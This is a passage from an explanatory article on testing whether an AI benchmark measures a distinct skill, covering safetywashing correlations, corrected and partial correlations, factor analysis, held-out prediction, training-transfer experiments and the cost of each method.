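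Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned the use of correlation and argued that a benchmark is useful for safetywashing if its score rises a lot when capability rises, which the slope of the regression line measures directly. If capability is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the safety scores. A test on which all models score between 70% and 72% could therefore correlate perfectly with capability and still give a company almost nothing to advertise. adamk largely agreed, and said the paper used correlations mainly to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

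Ren and colleagues also considered comparing safety techniques on the same model to hold capability fixed. They doubt that this norm would last, because developers can raise their scores on a popular benchmark by releasing stronger models. They would rather build the control for capability into the metric, as calibration error does. Even then, authors would need to recalculate the metric's correlation with capability for new models. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and expected sycophancy to change in the same way.

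## Stronger tests of whether a skill is distinct

A single correlation between a benchmark and an older test fits several explanations. Researchers can rule some of them out with further checks that could disprove the claim that the skill is distinct. The simplest checks only need extra calculations on existing scores. More convincing ones require a second test, a much larger table of scores, or evidence other than benchmark scores.

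### A corrected correlation with a range fixed in advance

Developers who predict a correlation in advance should predict its value after correction for random error. They should also choose the models and the method of estimating reliability beforehand. For the invented geometry test, correcting the observed correlation of 0.75 with AIME gives 0.93, 0.90 or 0.83, depending on which of the three reliability estimates is used. Someone who chose the estimate after seeing these results could make the tests look nearly identical or clearly different.

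Freiesleben recommends making such predictions about several other skills before writing any questions, and notes that checking them is easier with AI models than with people, who rarely agree to take dozens of tests.

Suppose the geometry test's developers chose KR-20 and predicted a corrected correlation between 0.66 and 0.88. The result, 0.83, is in that range. But its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.02, so the developers can't rule out that both tests measure exactly the same thing. With twelve models, the interval would exclude 1 only if the observed correlation were below 0.69.

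The number of models needed for the interval to exclude 1 depends heavily on reliability. If the observed correlation stayed at 0.75, it would take 18 models under the KR-20 reliabilities. It would take 71 under the binomial formula with each model's own score, and 162 if every model's error were as large as at a score of 50%. These figures treat the reliabilities as known. Resampling the models many times, and recalculating both the correlation and the reliabilities each time, gives an interval that also accounts for uncertainty in the reliabilities.

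An interval entirely above 0.95, for example, would be strong evidence against a distinct skill. One that runs from 0.34 to 1.02 is inconclusive. An interval that excludes 1 shows only that something other than random error separates the two tests, and that could be the answer format rather than a distinct skill.

### A second test of the same skill

A second geometry test gives stronger evidence if another team builds it with a different answer format and the developers remove the effect of models' overall strength from both sets of scores. If geometry is a separate skill, the residuals from the two tests should still correlate.

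Suppose each geometry test correlates with overall strength at 0.85. Their partial correlation is then:

partial r = (r − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = (r − 0.7225) / 0.2775

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the two geometry tests. The table shows three possible results for the twelve invented models.

| Correlation between the geometry tests | Partial correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
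| 0.70 | −0.08 | −0.65 to 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.39 to 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.06 to 0.90 |

In the invented matrix of multiple-choice and written tests, the two geometry tests correlate at 0.70. Overall strength alone would produce 0.72, so even a correlation this high gives no sign of a shared geometric skill. If the correlation were 0.90, the two tests would share about 18% of their variance beyond overall strength, which is most of the 22% that overall strength and random error leave unexplained in the first test.

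The developers also need to check the partial correlation between each geometry test and AIME. For the first test, it is −0.07. If the second has a similar value, a partial correlation of 0.64 between the geometry tests suggests that they share a skill specific to geometry. If both geometry tests had partial correlations of about 0.6 with AIME, the shared skill would more likely be mathematics in general.

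Twelve models are barely enough even for the clearest result in the table. An 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero would require 18 independent models if the true partial correlation were 0.64, and 48 if it were 0.40.

Researchers can partly run this check on real benchmarks. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 narrow abilities and estimated each one for 41 models. They made separate estimates from MATH-500, the mathematics questions in MMLU, and those in MMLU-Pro. Nineteen abilities had more than ten questions in every benchmark. For 14 of these, the estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks, and the median correlation across all comparisons was 0.66.

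These correlations are useful evidence that the estimates are not just noise, but they also reflect overall strength. If every estimate correlated with overall strength at 0.81, two estimates would typically correlate at 0.66 even if none of the abilities were separate. It would be evidence of separate abilities if geometry estimates from two benchmarks correlated more strongly with each other than with algebra estimates.

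### How the choice of control changes the result

*SkillEval* (October 2026) applied progressively stricter controls to its skill estimates. It used a language model to list the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, grouped the lists into 100 skills, and estimated how well each of 3,811 models had mastered each skill. The average partial correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.135 and then to 0.021 as the controls went from overall accuracy to benchmarks to subtasks. These averages cover the 41 skills with at least ten questions held back from training.

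Controlling for benchmarks lowered the results for both real and shuffled skill labels, mainly because it removed differences between whole benchmarks, which both sets of labels had picked up. The result for shuffled labels fell from 0.22 to −0.02. Real labels therefore beat shuffled ones by about 0.155 with this second control, compared with about 0.13 with the first, so the evidence for separate skills remained.

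So there is modest evidence that some skills are narrower than a benchmark, but no evidence that any are narrower than a subtask. Three annotators also judged that 83.6% of sampled questions needed the skill assigned to them. This supports the accuracy of the labels, but it doesn't show that the skills are distinct, because a question can need a skill that never varies separately from the others.

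*SkillEval* did worse on new benchmarks. When its developers trained it on three benchmarks and predicted answers on the other two, the AUC was 0.469, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Fifteen of the 100 skills had no training questions in that experiment, which explains some of the failure. But most questions in IFEval, the harder of the two benchmarks to predict, involved only skills with training questions. A skill profile that predicts answers only on the benchmarks used to build it is weak evidence of a general skill.

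### Whether the tests form their own factor

If researchers have several tests of the claimed skill, they can use factor analysis to check whether those tests form a group. They collect scores on these tests and many others, decide how many factors the correlations support, and estimate each test's loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the test and the factor are related. Geometry, for example, would form its own factor if all the geometry tests had high loadings on one factor and low loadings on the others, while the other tests showed the reverse. The result counts against a distinct skill if one factor is enough for all the tests or if the geometry tests load on different factors.

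One new benchmark can't form a factor by itself. Three tests of the skill are a sensible minimum, because a factor based on only two may reflect little more than a quirk they share.

Researchers can also easily find factors that aren't there. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues compared six structures. The most flexible had a general factor plus six benchmark factors that were free to correlate. It fitted the correlations best but predicted held-out answers less well than two simpler structures. Its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a single general factor and 0.95 for a general factor with uncorrelated benchmark factors. The flexible structures still fitted well when they randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark's name describes a real skill. Researchers should also report how well the structure predicts new answers and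 how much worse it fits with shuffled benchmark labels.

In the same study, Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of each benchmark's factor with and without a general factor in the structure. Comparing the two estimates gives a rough idea of which benchmarks measure something distinct.

| Benchmark | Reliability without a general factor | Reliability with a general factor |
|---|---|---|
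| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH, hardest level | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BBH | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MuSR | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Models with the same score on the general factor still differ consistently on IFEval and MATH, but much less so on MMLU-Pro and BBH. This agrees with Sha and Zhao's finding that MMLU-Pro and BBH rank models in nearly the same order. The values would probably be higher with full benchmarks, because Hardy and colleagues fitted the structures to samples of the questions. The values also can't separate a mathematical skill from the effects of MATH's answer format or of leaked questions, because MATH is the only mathematics benchmark in the set.

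### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Another approach is to hide one benchmark and predict its scores from the rest. If several factors predict those scores better than one overall index does, then models' strengths and weaknesses provide information that the index leaves out.

In *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026), Zhu ran both this test and a factor analysis on data from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had 548 model configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and the 421 configurations with enough scores, but the main tests used only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

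Four of the benchmarks were meant to resemble paid work. GDPval compares models' answers on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets tasks on a computer's command line, τ³-Banking simulates banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests the use of software tools. Zhu wanted to know whether these four economic benchmarks measure something different from the other eight, which cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

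Zhu fixed the thresholds in advance.

| Prediction | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The leading factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Yes |
| Removing the date trend reduces that factor's share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | A retained factor on which all four load at 0.40 or more | Only one factor retained | No |
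| Several factors predict them better than one index | Interval above zero, and a majority of the four better predicted | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), three of four | Yes |

The third prediction failed by a tenth of a point, and Zhu reported it as a failure. The 95% interval for that reduction runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data could hardly have settled whether the prediction was right. Under the original plan of one entry per model, the reduction was 24.1 points, and the prediction would have passed. Zhu's records show that the plan existed 59 minutes before the data, but Zhu did not deposit it publicly until later. That is weaker proof than advance registration, but reporting two failed predictions makes the results more credible.

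For the factor test, Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data. Each of the twelve benchmarks was scaled to a variance of 1, so the total variance was 12. The first component accounted for 9.53 (79.4%), compared with 1.79 in random data. The second accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 in random data, so Zhu kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, after removing the date trend, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. Zhu treats this pattern as exploratory, and the loadings are imprecise, with an interval for τ²-Bench from 0.10 to 0.78.

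For the prediction test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark and divided the 96 configurations into five groups. Using four of the groups, Zhu estimated three factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fitted a formula linking those factors to the hidden scores. Zhu used the formula to predict the hidden scores in the fifth group. Zhu repeated this for every group and every economic benchmark, then compared the errors with those from a formula that used only the average of the other eleven benchmarks.

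The average alone predicted 77.1% of the variance, and three factors predicted 80.8%. With the scores' variance set to 1, the mean squared error fell by 0.037, and the typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The improvement is small but fairly consistent. Among the 89 distinct models with complete scores, the mean squared error fell by almost the same amount (0.038).

### Why the two results differ

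The two results are compatible. The factor rule requires a second dimension large enough to stand out from random data, while the prediction test can detect a small improvement in accuracy. Zhu adds that 96 configurations are few for the factor rule but adequate for the prediction test.

The factor rule was also very hard to pass on these data. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven components. To reach the threshold of 1.57, the second component would have needed 64% of that remainder. Random data have no dominant component, so far more variance is left for their second component. The failure to find an economic factor is therefore weak evidence that no such skill exists. Other rules keep more factors. One common criterion would have kept four in Zhu's data, and Zhu cites a study of 60 models that kept eight.

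The prediction result is also limited evidence for a distinct economic skill, because three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by more (0.048 on average) than predictions of the economic ones (0.037). So a single index loses information about benchmarks in general. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu also kept the other three as predictors. Hiding all four at once would have been a stronger test, and Zhu acknowledges not running it.

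The result also depends on the type of formula. With linear methods, using three factors improved predictions by 0.037 and 0.036. With two methods based on decision trees, which split models into groups by a series of cut-offs, it made predictions much worse (−0.23 and −0.18). The plan hadn't specified a method. Zhu reasonably prefers the linear ones because they had the smallest errors, and the decision trees may have done worse because they had too little data. Overall strength seems to be spread across the three factor scores, since the first one alone predicted only 11% of the variance. A linear formula can add the scores, while decision trees have to approximate the sum in steps and need more than 96 cases to do it well. Anyone repeating the test should still name the method beforehand.

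Zhu recommends that benchmark developers run both tests. A benchmark that passes both adds a new skill, one that passes only the prediction test shares some finer structure with existing benchmarks, and one that passes neither repeats the general trend. But the last conclusion doesn't always follow, because a benchmark that measured something entirely new would also fail both tests. No combination of older benchmarks would predict it, so three factors would do no better than one. A benchmark of random scores would fail in the same way. Zhu recognizes the problem with entirely new skills and says that a skill absent from the other benchmarks needs outside evidence.

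It also helps to compare the share of variance that other benchmarks predict with the test's reliability. If a dozen other benchmarks predicted 80% of the variance in the invented geometry scores, and the test's reliability were 0.94, up to 14% of the variance would be consistent differences between models that the other benchmarks didn't capture. If they predicted 93%, there would be almost no room for a distinct skill. Comparing how well one ability and two abilities explain answers to individual questions, as Desai and colleagues did, can then show whether the remaining differences affect particular answers.

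However, a benchmark can be hard to predict even if it doesn't measure a distinct skill. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) introduces BenchPress, a method for predicting a new model's missing scores from the known scores. Its accuracy depends on how many scores are available for the model and the benchmark, whether the data include similar models and benchmarks, and how recent the data are. A geometry test could therefore be hard to predict just because few similar models have been tested on it.

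### Training on one skill and testing another

All these methods compare models that differ in many ways at once, whereas a training experiment changes one thing. It can also distinguish whether models have one underlying ability or many abilities that developers improve together, the two possibilities that Epoch AI described.

To test whether geometry is a distinct skill, researchers could train some copies of a model on geometry problems and others on algebra problems, with equal amounts of data and computing power. Suppose geometry training raised geometry scores by 15 points and algebra scores by 4, while algebra training raised geometry scores by 5 and algebra scores by 14. The two skills would then be at least partly separate. If both kinds of training raised both scores by about 12 points, that would be evidence against a distinct geometry skill, even if the two tests were only moderately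 correlated. Researchers could also train a third set of copies on something unrelated to measure how much of any gain comes from learning to finish answers and present them correctly.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, to train a base model on one subject at a time. Training on mathematics raised the model's average score on puzzles from 9.07 to 24.08 with one dataset and 21.13 with the other, but made it worse at coding. Mathematics and puzzles therefore seem to share something that coding doesn't, even though scores on all three would probably correlate positively across a wide range of models. However, some of the gain on puzzles may come from following instructions better, because before this training the model had trouble with rules such as using every number exactly once.

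Transfer can also work in only one direction. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base improved on MATH-500 after training on any of four subjects, but it improved on logic and puzzles mainly after training on those subjects themselves. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, coding and science, but helped little with logic, simulation and questions about tables. The paper suggests that models learned a lot about the first three in their original training, and that almost any reasoning practice helps them use it.

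That explanation makes gains on MATH-500 hard to interpret. If training on any subject raises the score, the gain may reflect better use of existing knowledge rather than a skill shared with that subject. Qwen models may also have seen MATH-500 problems before. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games raised algebra performance by 21.8%, although the models made little progress on the games. The algebra gain therefore probably didn't come from skill at games.

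A lack of transfer is therefore better evidence that two skills are separate than transfer is that they are shared, provided that the training clearly improved performance on its own subject. Even then, the result applies only to the model and training method tested, and a larger model might show transfer where a smaller one doesn't.

### Predicting results outside benchmarks

The most practical reason to want a separate geometry score is that it predicts a useful outcome that AIME doesn't. Freiesleben gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, which makes sense only if the score correlates strongly with success at that task. For geometry, the outcome might be the share of a model's technical drawings that engineers accept without changes.

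Researchers would first predict the outcome from AIME and a general index, then add the geometry score. If this raised R² from 0.50 to 0.62, the geometry test would provide useful information, whatever we call the skill. If R² hardly changed, and the sample was large enough to detect a change, engineers could ignore the test for this purpose. It might still measure a distinct skill that doesn't matter for technical drawings.

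Such evidence is rare. Bean and colleagues found comparisons with more realistic settings in only 23 of the articles they reviewed and no such comparison in 308. They classed 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI agents should be judged by how well they predict later results. It proposes an experiment on agents that help maintain industrial equipment but does not carry it out. It also has no data linking rankings to outcomes such as false alarms or how often human operators overrule an agent.

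Uses of benchmark scores can also depend on more than the order of the models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines benchmark scores into a capability scale to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. Removing six benchmarks with possible leaks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it reduced the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of price by 0.40 under one correction for measurement error and by 0.17 under another, though the smaller reduction could have been due to chance. A benchmark that looks redundant in a correlation table may therefore still matter when someone uses the distances between scores.

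### Cost and the number of models

The figures below are rough guides for the invented geometry test and assume that the models are independent.

| Method | Models needed | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 18 to 162, depending on reliability | Results on each question of both tests |
| Second geometry test | 18 for a strong shared skill, 48 for a moderate one | Writing and checking new questions |
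| Factor analysis | 100 or more | At least three geometry tests and many others |
| Held-out prediction | About 100 | Complete scores on about a dozen benchmarks |
| Training experiment | One, preferably several | Repeated training runs |
| Real outcomes | About 30 for a rise in R² from 0.50 to 0.62 | Collecting outcomes for every model |

Running the models often costs less than writing the questions. If 100 models each attempt 100 questions four times, they produce 40,000 answers. At 10,000 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, this would cost $2,000. Writing 100 sound geometry questions could easily cost more.

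Finding enough independent models is harder. Even Zhu's 89 distinct models include many from the same developers. Adding old or small models to reach 100 widens the range of ability, which raises every correlation. Training experiments avoid this problem because they compare copies of the same model, but they need access to its weights.

For most benchmark teams, a second test by independent authors is probably the best use of a limited budget. It can expose both a badly written first test and a skill that exists only in one answer format, and a few dozen models may be enough. Factor analysis better suits organisations that already run dozens of benchmarks on every new model. A team with twelve models and one geometry test would learn little from factor analysis, and could do more by publishing the answers to every question so that others can add models later.
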